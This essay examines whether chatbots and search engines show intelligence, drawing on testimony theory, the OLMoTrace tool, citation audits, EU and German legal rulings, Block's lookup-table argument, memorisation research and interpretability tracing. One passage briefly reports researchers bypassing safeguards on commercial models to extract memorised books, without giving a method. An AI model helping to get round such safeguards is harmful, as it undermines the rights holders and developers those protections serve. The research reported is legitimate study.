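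There is little evidence on toning down chatbots' human-like cues. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 studies and found little empirical work that leads to specific design advice. It also describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Klein, which found that human-like cues in text chatbots have a small positive effect on social responses such as trust and rapport, though the effect varied with the kind of cue and the task.

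By comparison, Anderl and colleagues found a fairly large difference in social presence between an encyclopedia page and a chat. The two results measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Still, they suggest that much of the impression comes from the conversation itself and would remain if a chatbot stopped using emojis and the word "I".

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep chatbots humanlike. A week after launch, Microsoft described people's use of the new Bing for "social entertainment" as a promising market that it hadn't fully foreseen.

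## Chatbots that cite sources, and whether the law counts them as search engines

When Bing's chatbot advised Roose on buying a rake, it gave links to web pages. By Philip L's first reason, the links should have counted against the chatbot, because they showed that its advice came from people who had written about rakes. But people also get most of their knowledge from other people. For example, they know how old they are, even though they learned their date of birth from their parents or a certificate.

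### Knowledge from other people

Philosophers call this testimony, which covers anything people learn from what others say or write. People can learn this way even when the person relaying the information contributes very little. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a schoolteacher who rejects evolution for religious reasons but teaches it accurately because that is her job. Her pupils come to know that humans evolved from an earlier species, although she doesn't believe it and so, on the usual view, doesn't know it.

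If a teacher can pass on knowledge she lacks, a program may be able to as well. So a correct answer doesn't by itself show that a search engine or a chatbot knows anything.

People usually do more with testimony than pass it on. They understand it at least well enough to use it, so someone who reads that George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans can work out that a woman wrote *Middlemarch*. They also weigh their sources. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker argues that listeners should watch for signs that a speaker is dishonest or doesn't know the subject. People also answer for what they repeat. On Richard Moran's account, telling somebody something is a way of vouching for it, so if a man tells a friend that the last train leaves at eleven when it leaves at ten, she can fairly blame him.

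Search engines and chatbots share some of these abilities:

| | Search engine | Chatbot without search | Search-connected chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the answer | few signs of it | some signs, such as handling follow-up questions | the same signs |
| Weighs sources | yes, by links, clicks and relevance | not while answering, because it has no sources to look at | yes, and it can compare their contents |
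| Answers for what it passes on | no | no | no |

Search engines evaluate sources better than their reputation suggests. Google's PageRank scored pages by the links to them, while a chatbot that answers only from its weights evaluates no pages. A chatbot connected to search can go further. If one page names a film's director and a newer page reports that he has left, the chatbot can point out the conflict, while an ordinary results page leaves the user to notice it.

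None of these systems vouches for anything in Moran's sense. A chatbot may apologise for a mistake, but it loses nothing by being wrong, and it may repeat the mistake to the next user. Anyone who wants to complain has to find the person who wrote the page or the company that runs the program.

The first reason therefore conflates where an answer came from with what the system did with it. If a search engine isn't intelligent, that is because it can return a sentence without understanding it, whether or not it shows the source.

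The first reason has some merit, though. A teacher who finds the original of a pupil's brilliant essay on a website rightly thinks less of the pupil's work. The discovery doesn't change what the pupil did, but it removes the teacher's reason for thinking she worked it out herself. If someone could find the originals of a chatbot's answers, that might likewise remove a reason for thinking the chatbot intelligent.

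### Matching a reply to its training text

Philip L was right that nobody could run this check on ChatGPT in early 2024. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does part of this check for the OLMo models, predecessors of Olmo 3. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes these models, publishes their training data. Once a model has finished its reply, the tool highlights passages that also occur word for word in that data and shows the documents that contain them.

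The training data for one of these models, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, far too much to read through for every reply. OLMoTrace therefore sorts the data in advance, rather like a dictionary. Suppose the training data consists of only two documents, "George Eliot wrote Middlemarch" and "Middlemarch is a long novel". The program takes each word together with everything after it in the same document, and puts the results in alphabetical order:

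1. a long novel
2. Eliot wrote Middlemarch
3. George Eliot wrote Middlemarch
4. is a long novel
5. long novel
6. Middlemarch
7. Middlemarch is a long novel
8. novel
9. wrote Middlemarch

Suppose the model replies "George Eliot wrote a long novel", which would go between entries 2 and 3 in this list. The entry that shares the most opening words with the reply must be one of those two neighbours, and entry 3 shares "George Eliot wrote". The program repeats this for the part of the reply starting at "Eliot", then the part starting at "wrote", and so on, and throws away any match that lies inside a longer one. This leaves "George Eliot wrote" and "a long novel".

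To find a place in a sorted list, a program can look at the middle entry, discard the half it doesn't need and repeat. For 4.6 trillion entries, this takes about 42 steps.

OLMoTrace is in effect a search engine for a chatbot's training data. Many of the matches it finds are everyday phrases that are of no use to the user, so it scores each match by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens. It keeps the matches with the lowest scores, which tend to be long or to contain rare words. For a reply of 458 tokens, the average length in the researchers' test, it would keep 23 matches. It then fetches up to ten documents for each match, merges the overlapping ones and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula for scoring how well a document's words fit a query. In the test, finding the matches and fetching the documents took about 4.5 seconds per reply.

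Liu and colleagues give three examples of what the tool finds. A model said Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool retrieved documents with the same wording. In a story in the style of Tolkien, "I'm going on an adventure" matched fan fiction about hobbits. When a model solved a competition problem in combinatorics, the line of its working that calculates the 210 ways to choose four things from ten appeared word for word in the training data.

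These matches prove less than finding the original of a copied essay would. In the toy example, each half of "George Eliot wrote a long novel" appears in a training document, but neither document makes the whole claim. The nonsensical reply "George Eliot is a long novel" would match just as well, in the pieces "George Eliot" and "is a long novel". Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as evidence for a reply or assuming that they caused it. The model may have memorised the line about choosing four things from ten, or it may have been able to work it out without having seen it.

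OLMoTrace also misses anything the model has rephrased. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test on computer code in which variables and other items had been renamed. The renaming broke long matches into short pieces that many documents share. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top, although it did better on passages of seven tokens. If a chatbot learned a fact from one page and rephrased it, OLMoTrace could miss the source in the same way.

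The claim that nobody can trace a chatbot's answers is therefore only partly out of date. If a developer has published a chatbot's training data, anyone can now search it for word-for-word matches with the chatbot's answers, but OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's. The matches also don't show which documents produced an answer. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training text affected an answer, address this more directly, but Liu and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens.

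OLMoTrace does provide a test of the first reason. It runs after the model has finished, so the reply is the same whether or not the user turns the tool on. Showing the sources can therefore change only an observer's estimate of the model's intelligence, as the original essay changed the teacher's estimate of her pupil.

### Citations that don't support the answer

A search-connected chatbot cites pages it found on the web, but the model may have been able to give the same answer without them, so a citation does not necessarily show where the answer came from. For example, a model that can already name the author of *Middlemarch* might still search for a page about George Eliot and cite it. To test whether the page affected the answer, a researcher could edit the page to credit Charles Dickens with the novel and see whether the answer changes too.

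People also add citations afterwards. A historian who has known a date for years may look up a reference only when she writes the footnote. The footnote doesn't show how she learned the date, but readers can use it to check the date. For that purpose, a citation only has to lead to a page that supports the answer, but several audits suggest that many don't.

In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by the Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar tested eight chatbots that can search the web. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each chatbot an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The chatbots answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The researchers had picked excerpts for which an ordinary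 Google search listed the original article among its first three results. Google was clearly better than the chatbots at showing where these excerpts came from.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and rated about 3,000 replies. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading citations, in 31% of the replies and major accuracy problems in 20%.

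Both audits tested systems from 2025. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) gives newer figures for Google's AI Overviews. The start-up Oumi analysed them for the New York Times and found that 91% of the answers written with Google's Gemini 3 model were correct. However, the pages Google linked to did not back up 56% of those correct answers. For every 100 answers, that works out like this:

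| Answer | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct, and the linked pages support it | about 40 |
| Correct, but the linked pages don't support it | about 51 |
| Wrong | about 9 |

The audits set different tasks, so they can't show whether citations are improving.

The 51 correct but unsupported answers are the most relevant to the first reason. The pages that Google's system linked to can't fully explain how it got these right. The answers may have come from the model's weights or from pages that the system read but didn't link to, and Oumi's figures don't distinguish between the two. Either way, a user who assumed that the program had simply copied from the linked pages would be mistaken.

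### ChatGPT as a search engine under EU law

The law may have to treat chatbots that search the web and cite pages as search engines. The EU's main law on online services, the Digital Services Act, has a category for Very Large Online Search Engines, and the European Commission designated ChatGPT as one on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first chatbot in this category, which carries the Act's strictest duties.

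The text of the act, available from the Council of the European Union, defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns results "in any format" in which they can find related information. A search engine can count as "very large" if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, OpenAI reported about 159.1 million such users for ChatGPT's search function over the six months to 31 March 2026.

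That figure leaves out many people who use ChatGPT. Under the act, someone is a user of a search engine only if they have submitted a query and seen information the service indexed. A person who asks ChatGPT to improve a wedding speech probably wouldn't count.

Before the decision, people disagreed about whether a written answer is a search result. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the Commission should judge the service by its function and include chatbots that synthesise answers instead of listing links. The Commission reached the same result. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission as calling ChatGPT "a hybrid service" because it responds to users' prompts in various ways, "including by searching the web".

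It's less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, relies on Politico's reporting that the designation leaves out most conversations. The new duties should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to list the candidates in a local election, but they may not apply if the user then discusses whom to vote for, even though that conversation could influence the vote more.

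Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, agree that the chat function doesn't necessarily search the web, but argue that it could count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess along with those of its service. These duties start to apply in January 2027, so nobody yet knows how the Commission will interpret them. Vermeulen and Lemoine also note that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study such risks. The data might help researchers learn how ChatGPT chooses the sources it cites, which audits of its published replies can't show.

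The Commission could have classed ChatGPT as an online platform, the act's other large category, which includes social networks. Platforms store and spread information that their users provide, and the act shields them from liability for it under certain conditions. Stan argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its replies were other people's content.

The legal category can also depend on where a company puts its chatbot. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source compared ChatGPT to a search engine because it can send users to a website. The source said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT were part of a social network, as Grok is. Moving the same language model to another product could therefore change its legal category without changing what it can do. The designation shows that people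 use ChatGPT to search the web, but it isn't evidence of how intelligent ChatGPT is.

### Who is responsible for a false answer

When a program produces a false statement about somebody, courts face the question of who made the statement. This sounds closer to the question about minds.

A US law, Section 230, stops courts from treating online services as the publishers of information that someone else provided. At a Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that an AI program that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that the law would not protect what it writes. His list closely follows the wording of Section 230. But the case was about videos that YouTube recommended, and the Court resolved it that May without interpreting Section 230. Gorsuch's tentative remark does not bind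 lower courts.

OpenAI won the best-known American ruling on defamation by a chatbot for other reasons. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely said it accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025. The court found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, since OpenAI warned users about errors and the journalist soon established that the story was untrue. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he was harmed.

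A year later, a regional court in Munich, Germany, took almost the opposite view of such warnings in LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May. The case concerned two related publishing companies. When someone searched Google for a company's name together with the German word for "scam", a search Google's autocomplete had suggested, an AI Overview associated the publishers with fraud and subscription traps. The Overview cited a law firm's warning about other companies unconnected with the publishers.

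Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains the German rule that Google relied on. A search engine that only lists other people's pages is indirectly liable, which means it has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. A company that makes its own statement is directly liable from the start. Google argued that the rule for search engines should apply because an AI Overview merely displays third-party information.

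The court disagreed. It found that the Overview had evaluated and combined the material in its own words, and had included a claim about a connection between the companies that appeared in none of the linked pages. German courts had protected search engines partly because a duty to check every result would threaten how they work. The court also found that users can manage without AI Overviews, because the ordinary list of links already helps them navigate the web.

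Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to The Decoder, the judges replied that a false statement can still do harm even if a reader could disprove it with more research. They compared the Overview to a newspaper teaser, for which the newspaper is liable even if the full article corrects the impression. They also noted that the publishers couldn't sue over the linked pages, because those pages didn't contain the false claims. If Google were not responsible either, the publishers would have had little chance of a remedy.

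This fits the audit of AI Overviews. When the linked pages don't contain a claim, nobody who wrote them has vouched for it, whereas an older search engine could at least point to an author.

The Munich decision is an interim injunction, and ABP Live's *German Court Holds Google Responsible For Fake AI Responses* reported that Google would appeal. Other German courts have moved in the same direction. Vetrugno cites a Frankfurt court that accepted in principle that Google could be liable for AI Overviews on competition grounds, and a Hamburg court that held a company responsible for something a chatbot made up. In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm reached a similar result under unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may settle more than the Munich case does.

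The Munich ruling is compatible with ChatGPT's designation as a search engine, even though the ruling treats an AI-written answer as the company's own content. The Commission was deciding which companies must assess the risks of their services, while the court was deciding who had to stop a false statement. A service can count as a search engine when risk assessments are at issue and still lose a search engine's protection for a particular sentence.

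None of these decisions implies that the program has a mind. The Munich court held Google liable rather than the model, just as a court would hold a newspaper company liable for a false headline. It also considered whether an AI Overview deserves the protection that the law gives to opinions. It gave that protection little weight because an AI's opinion expresses nobody's conviction and is only "the result of an algorithm".

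Having a mind does not always make someone liable, either. A newsagent understands English, but the law often excuses her for unknowingly selling a libellous paper because she only passed on what others wrote.

The court's distinction between listing pages and composing new statements is real, and would be even if Google showed both in the same typeface. But composing a new statement takes very little intelligence. Even ELIZA could do it, by inserting a user's words into a stock reply.

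## A lookup table that can converse, and books stored in a language model

The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that could, in principle, hold a sensible conversation just by looking up replies that people wrote in advance. It recalls replies without composing or inferring anything. If such a machine would still be intelligent, it makes little sense to deny search engines intelligence on the grounds that they only retrieve.

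### Block's machine

Block was attacking a definition, based on the Turing test, that counts something as intelligent, at least in conversation, if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. "Intelligent" here means able to think at all, not cleverer than somebody else. Block knew that mindless programs can fool human judges, citing ELIZA, so he left the judges out and supposed that somebody could say exactly which replies are sensible.

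He then imagined every conversation that two parties could type in an hour. The number is huge but finite, because both the vocabulary and the time are limited. A team of programmers goes through these conversations and keeps the ones in which the second party always responds sensibly. To give that party a consistent personality, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said.

When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the user types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far and prints the fourth line of one of them.

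Suppose a user asks who wrote *Middlemarch*, and the machine prints "George Eliot, dear". The user asks "Is it long?" and the machine prints "Very. I gave up at Christmas." The reply treats "it" as the novel, but a programmer, rather than the machine, worked that out, perhaps years earlier, and stored the result.

Block's argument goes roughly like this:

1. If the definition is right, anything that has the capacity to reply sensibly to any remark is intelligent.
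2. The machine has this capacity.
3. The machine is not intelligent.
4. So the definition is wrong, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

To support the third step, Block writes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that if it makes a good pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it.

Block's argument rules out only one way of producing replies, so systems unlike us might still think. He imagines Martians who write journal articles and make films that humans enjoy, but whose minds work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Unlike Searle's Chinese Room, his argument also allows that some computer programs might be intelligent. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, Block says, its intelligence would be its own, just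 as a child's intelligence is the child's own even though it came from the parents.

The argument also works for people. Block describes a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with the white pieces in one game and the black pieces in the other. He plays brilliantly against both by copying each grandmaster's moves in the other game. Anyone who learned how he did it would stop taking the games as evidence that he is good at chess. This supports Philip L's view that a system that only retrieves is not showing intelligence, however good its answers are.

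### Could the table be intelligent after all?

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports that almost everyone who hears Block's argument accepts it, but he thinks the third step is too quick because people need not have thought of the replies. Suppose scientists write an intelligent program that models a human mind. Another program could run it in advance on every possible input and store its replies in a table. Programmers often speed up software by doing calculations early and saving the results. McDermott argues that the table would then be an optimised version of the original program, with the same intelligence but a shorter lifespan, since it runs out after an hour.

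He also notices that the table would have to store pauses. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. If the machine answered both questions equally fast, the judge would catch it, so each stored reply needs a record of when to print each letter.

The pauses seem to count against McDermott's conclusion. The original program pauses because it is working on the division, whereas the table waits for a recorded number of milliseconds without dividing anything. It seems more natural to say that the table contains the results of earlier thinking, as a printed table of logarithms contains the results of earlier calculations. But McDermott claims only that we can't dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand, and he does show that its replies needn't come from human programmers.

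*Behaviorism and psychologism* criticises Block on different grounds. It accepts that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows this. One possible difference is that the machine can't discuss anything that happened after its programmers finished. Block considered this, and replied that a castaway who has missed 25 years of news is still intelligent.

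### How big the table would have to be

Nobody could build Block's machine. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each position in a conversation can hold any of them. A very short conversation of 100 tokens, about 75 words, could therefore be any of 50,000^100 strings, or about 10^470, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

Most of those strings are gibberish, but the number of plausible ones is still enormous. By a common estimate, English carries about one bit of information per character, because readers can guess much of what comes next. A hundred tokens are about 400 characters, so there are roughly 2^400, or 10^120, plausible strings.

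Block also describes a smaller machine that stores a single reply to each remark, so the table branches only when the user types. But users can type anything, even gibberish, and the machine must have a sensible reply to it. If the user types 50 of the 100 tokens, the table needs about 10^235 branches.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber uses this to defend the Turing test in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He grants that Block's machine is conceivable, then asks how long a conversation would have to be to expose one.

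A machine that does well on a few questions might have been lucky. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red area of unknown size. If 75 out of 100 darts land on red, the red area almost certainly covers more than half the board. By his calculation, the chance of being wrong is at most about 1 in 500 with 100 darts and 1 in 10^27 with 1,000. Likewise, a machine that deals sensibly with 75 out of 100 randomly chosen lines of questioning can almost certainly deal with more than half of all possible lines. A lookup table could do this only if it had stored replies to more than half of them.

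Physics limits how much a lookup table can store. Shieber puts the capacity of the universe at about 10^120 bits, but allows 10^200 to be generous. At one bit per character, a table of that size could cover only about 670 characters of conversation, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber shortened the limit further by considering how long signals take to travel. A machine the size of the universe couldn't fetch a reply from its far side in time. His calculations give these limits for a machine that talks at normal speed:

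| Machine | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe, ignoring travel time | 37 seconds |
| As large as possible, if signals must cross it in time to reply | 27 seconds |
| The same, with a stricter physical limit on storage | 18 seconds |
| One mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre | 6 seconds |

So a real machine that can talk sensibly for several minutes about anything can't rely only on looking up whole conversations. It must generalise, that is, handle many different remarks by the same method.

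### Whether impossibility matters

Block had anticipated the objection about size, and his own estimate was even larger. He assumed 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour-long conversation, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations. He replied that his argument needs only a machine that is logically possible. The claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly is about a concept, so one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute it. If somebody's definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject that definition without having a better one.

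He added that the machine might be physically possible if matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible and can therefore store unlimited information. Shieber answers that, under current physics, a region can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely its matter divides.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett dismissed such examples, calling the machine "Ned Block's Giant Lookup Table fantasy" in a passage that *GAZP vs. GLUT* quotes. In *Turing's Brainchild*, he defends Turing's test as scientific, because thinking, whatever it is, should have observable effects. McDermott reports a similar reply from Copeland and Proudfoot, who point out that Turing never defined thinking. On their reading, Turing claimed only that a machine that does well in his test does in fact think, so a machine that couldn't exist is no counterexample.

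Block and Shieber can both be right, because they answer different questions. Block shows that it is logically possible to converse sensibly without being intelligent. Shieber shows that when a real machine converses well on any subject for several minutes, we can set aside the explanation that it is only a lookup table. Shieber's result is more useful for deciding whether a particular chatbot is intelligent.

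His result depends on the questions being unpredictable, though. Many judges in the Turing tests that included ELIZA just made small talk, and a modest store of replies would cover a lot of that. Block himself suggested combining a relatively small set of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's, which might do as well as most people would in a long and boring test. A chatbot can also answer "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" from storage, even if physical limits prevent it from storing answers to every possible question.

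### How much a model has memorised

Researchers can measure whether a language model stores its training text. A common method is to split a passage from a book in two, give the model the first part, and read off the probability it assigns to each successive token of the second part. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the model would produce the second part exactly.

The result is very sensitive to small differences. For a continuation of 50 tokens, it works out like this:

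| Probability of each correct token | Chance of the exact continuation |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 61% |
| 90% | about 0.5% |
| 50% | less than one in a quadrillion |

A good novelist has many ways to continue a sentence, so a model that assigns 99% probability to every token in a long passage was almost certainly trained on that passage. The method can give false positives, because a model can continue a list of the months correctly without having memorised any particular document. It can also miss memorised content, because a test for exact matches fails when the model has stored a scene but words it slightly differently.

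Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download to see how much of 200 books they had memorised. In more than 3,000 experiments, they found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books entirely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given the book's first few words, it can reproduce nearly the whole text word for word.

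*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models from 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Gemini and Grok complied with requests to continue a passage from a book, but Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Attempts to recover books did not always succeed.

After pretraining, developers normally teach a model to refuse such requests, so a refusal doesn't show that the text is missing from the weights. A failed attempt to recover a book doesn't show this either, because another attempt might work.

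A single book takes up very little of a model. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* has about 77,000 words. At five characters per word and one bit per character, a perfect compressor could fit it into roughly 385,000 bits. Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion weights, typically stored at 16 bits each, or about 1.1 trillion bits in total, so the book needs about a three-millionth of the space.

OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, one of the models whose training data the OLMoTrace tool searches, could store at most around 3% of its whole training text word for word, and only if it used its weights for nothing else. It was trained on 4.6 trillion tokens. At about four characters per token and one bit per character, even a perfect compressor would need some 18 trillion bits to store them, and the model's 32 billion weights hold about 0.5 trillion. The estimate is rough because training data contains many duplicates,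 and extra copies take almost no additional space. Duplicates may also help explain why Harry Potter is an exception, since a model is trained on a much-copied book many times.

### Munich and London

In November 2025 two courts gave apparently opposite answers to the question of whether a model contains copies of the works it learned from.

The regional court in Munich that later ruled on Google's AI Overviews decided a case on 11 November between OpenAI and GEMA, the German society that manages rights for songwriters and composers. The case was about lyrics by nine well-known German authors, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, and that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them word for word in reply to simple queries.

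The court largely agreed. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was convinced that versions 4 and 4o contained the lyrics in a form that users could extract. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court counted both the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics shown to users as reproductions under copyright law. The court accepted that the legal exception for copying works to analyse them by computer covers assembling training data, but not training the model itself. Hogan Lovells list the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court.

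A week earlier, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith had ruled at the High Court in London in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, a photo agency, accused Stability AI of using its photographs to train the model. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that, by the time of the trial, Getty had accepted there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK and had dropped its claim about training. The main copyright question left was whether Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy" into the country in the form of the model.

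The judge in Getty's case against Stability AI accepted that something intangible can be an "article" in copyright law (Paul, Weiss, *Getty Images v Stability AI*), so the fact that a model is just a set of numbers did not rule it out. But Adde (2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*) reports that, on the evidence, the weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs. Getty lost on this point and received permission to appeal in December. According to Tobitt (2025), Getty argues that something can be an infringing copy even if nobody made an actual copy. That argument is about what the law means, so Getty could win the appeal without showing that its photographs are in the weights.

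The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich case involved lyrics that the model reproduced almost intact, whereas the London case involved photographs and an image generator, under a different law. Cooper and colleagues' results also suggest that there is no single answer to whether models contain the works they were trained on. The same company's models can contain one book and not another, so a court has to consider the particular work and model.

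Whether someone can get a work back out of a language model matters more than whether the model stores it as readable text. Model developers sometimes point out that a model contains only numbers. That is also true of a compressed file. A music file contains no sound, but people still accept that it can be a copy of a song.

### Is a language model a compressed database?

Some people go further and call a language model a compressed database of its training text. If it were only that, a chatbot would be much closer to Block's machine, or to a search engine, than it appears, because it would be retrieving text stored in an unusual format.

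The comparison has a sound mathematical basis. A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely text and long codes to unlikely text. With the best possible codes, a token that the model gave a probability of p takes −log₂ p bits. In the earlier *Middlemarch* example, "George", at 0.92, would take about 0.12 bits, and "Charles", at 0.01, about 6.6. Apart from the choice of unit, this is the same penalty that pretraining is designed to reduce, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text.

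But recovering a book compressed this way takes both the model and a file of codes, and people who chat with a language model have only the model. Ordinary prose takes around four bits per token, so 50 tokens would need a code of about 200 bits, and without it the exact wording is lost. If the model has memorised a 50-token passage and gives each token a 99% probability, the code for the whole passage is less than one bit, and the model can reproduce the passage more often than not without it. So the database description fits the first Harry Potter book in Llama 3.1 70B very well, but it doesn't fit most of the books that Cooper and colleagues tested.

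Defenders of the view can answer that the compression loses detail, as it does in a heavily compressed photograph, and that this would explain some of chatbots' errors. GEMA also complained that the chatbot had attributed altered lyrics to the lyricists, although the court dismissed that claim. An imperfect copy with the gaps filled in would likely produce such altered lyrics. A chatbot that invents a plausible date for a real event might also be filling a gap.

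Good answers to questions that nobody has asked before are harder for the view to explain. The participant who told researchers that ChatGPT would understand her paragraph about a painful foot had presumably written something that appears in no document. A database could return the most similar stored paragraph, but a useful reply has to take into account how her case differs.

*GAZP vs. GLUT* gives the example of a programmer who needs the product of any two numbers from 1 to 100. The programmer can store all 10,000 answers in a table or write a procedure that multiplies. The most compact version of the table is the multiplication procedure itself, plus a note that the numbers run from 1 to 100. Without the note, the procedure can also multiply 340 by 512, which was never in the table.

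Compression can therefore turn a store of answers into a method for working them out. The fact that a model compresses its training text doesn't settle whether it recalls answers or infers them, and it probably does some of each. For example, it might have memorised that 7 × 8 is 56 and learned a procedure for longer sums.

A method can also be very shallow. ELIZA's template for sentences about the user's family can handle an unlimited number of remarks that Weizenbaum never saw, and the whole script fits on a few pages. ELIZA is therefore not a lookup table in Block's sense, but it still doesn't understand what anyone tells it. Shieber's calculation shows that a chatbot that talks sensibly about anything must have some general methods, but not how good they are. To find out whether a model has combined facts or matched a familiar pattern, researchers have to look inside it while it works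 on a particular question.

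## Inference in language models: a traced answer and the Erdős problems

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have memorised this, since many web pages mention both cities, or it may have combined the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. Nobody can tell which from the answer alone, because both routes produce the same word. To find out, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the calculation inside the model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

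### From Dallas to Austin

A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which does calculations on the numbers it receives from earlier layers. These numbers are hard to interpret because a single artificial neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons with 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features have a recognisable meaning. For example, some are active in text about Texas, and others just before the model names a capital city.

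The researchers then calculated how much each active feature strengthened or weakened the others, left out the unimportant features and grouped those with similar meanings. They call the resulting diagram an attribution graph. In the graph for this sentence, the word "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that push the model towards naming a capital. Together, these features make "Austin" the most likely next word.

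The graph describes the imitation rather than Claude itself, so it is only a hypothesis about how Claude works. To test it, the researchers changed the activity of these features inside Claude. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, and Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude continued the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

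They also ran the same sentence with Oakland instead of Dallas, and noted which features stood for California. Then they went back to the sentence about Dallas, switched off the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

This is good evidence that Claude combined two facts. If it had only stored the whole sentence with its ending, as Block's imaginary lookup table would, there would be no representation of Texas inside it to replace. The model still recalls each fact, but it makes an inference when it uses the result of the first step, Texas, to choose the second fact. IBM's Watson could do something similar with some *Jeopardy!* clues, but it split them using rules its engineers had written, whereas Claude picked up the method while learning from text.

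Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct connection from the Dallas features to "Austin" that bypasses Texas. So Claude seems to have used a memorised association and a two-step inference at the same time, and both favoured the same answer. A person who grew up in Dallas would probably use both too.

### Adding 36 and 59

The same researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum as roughly 92. Another set handled only the last digits, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

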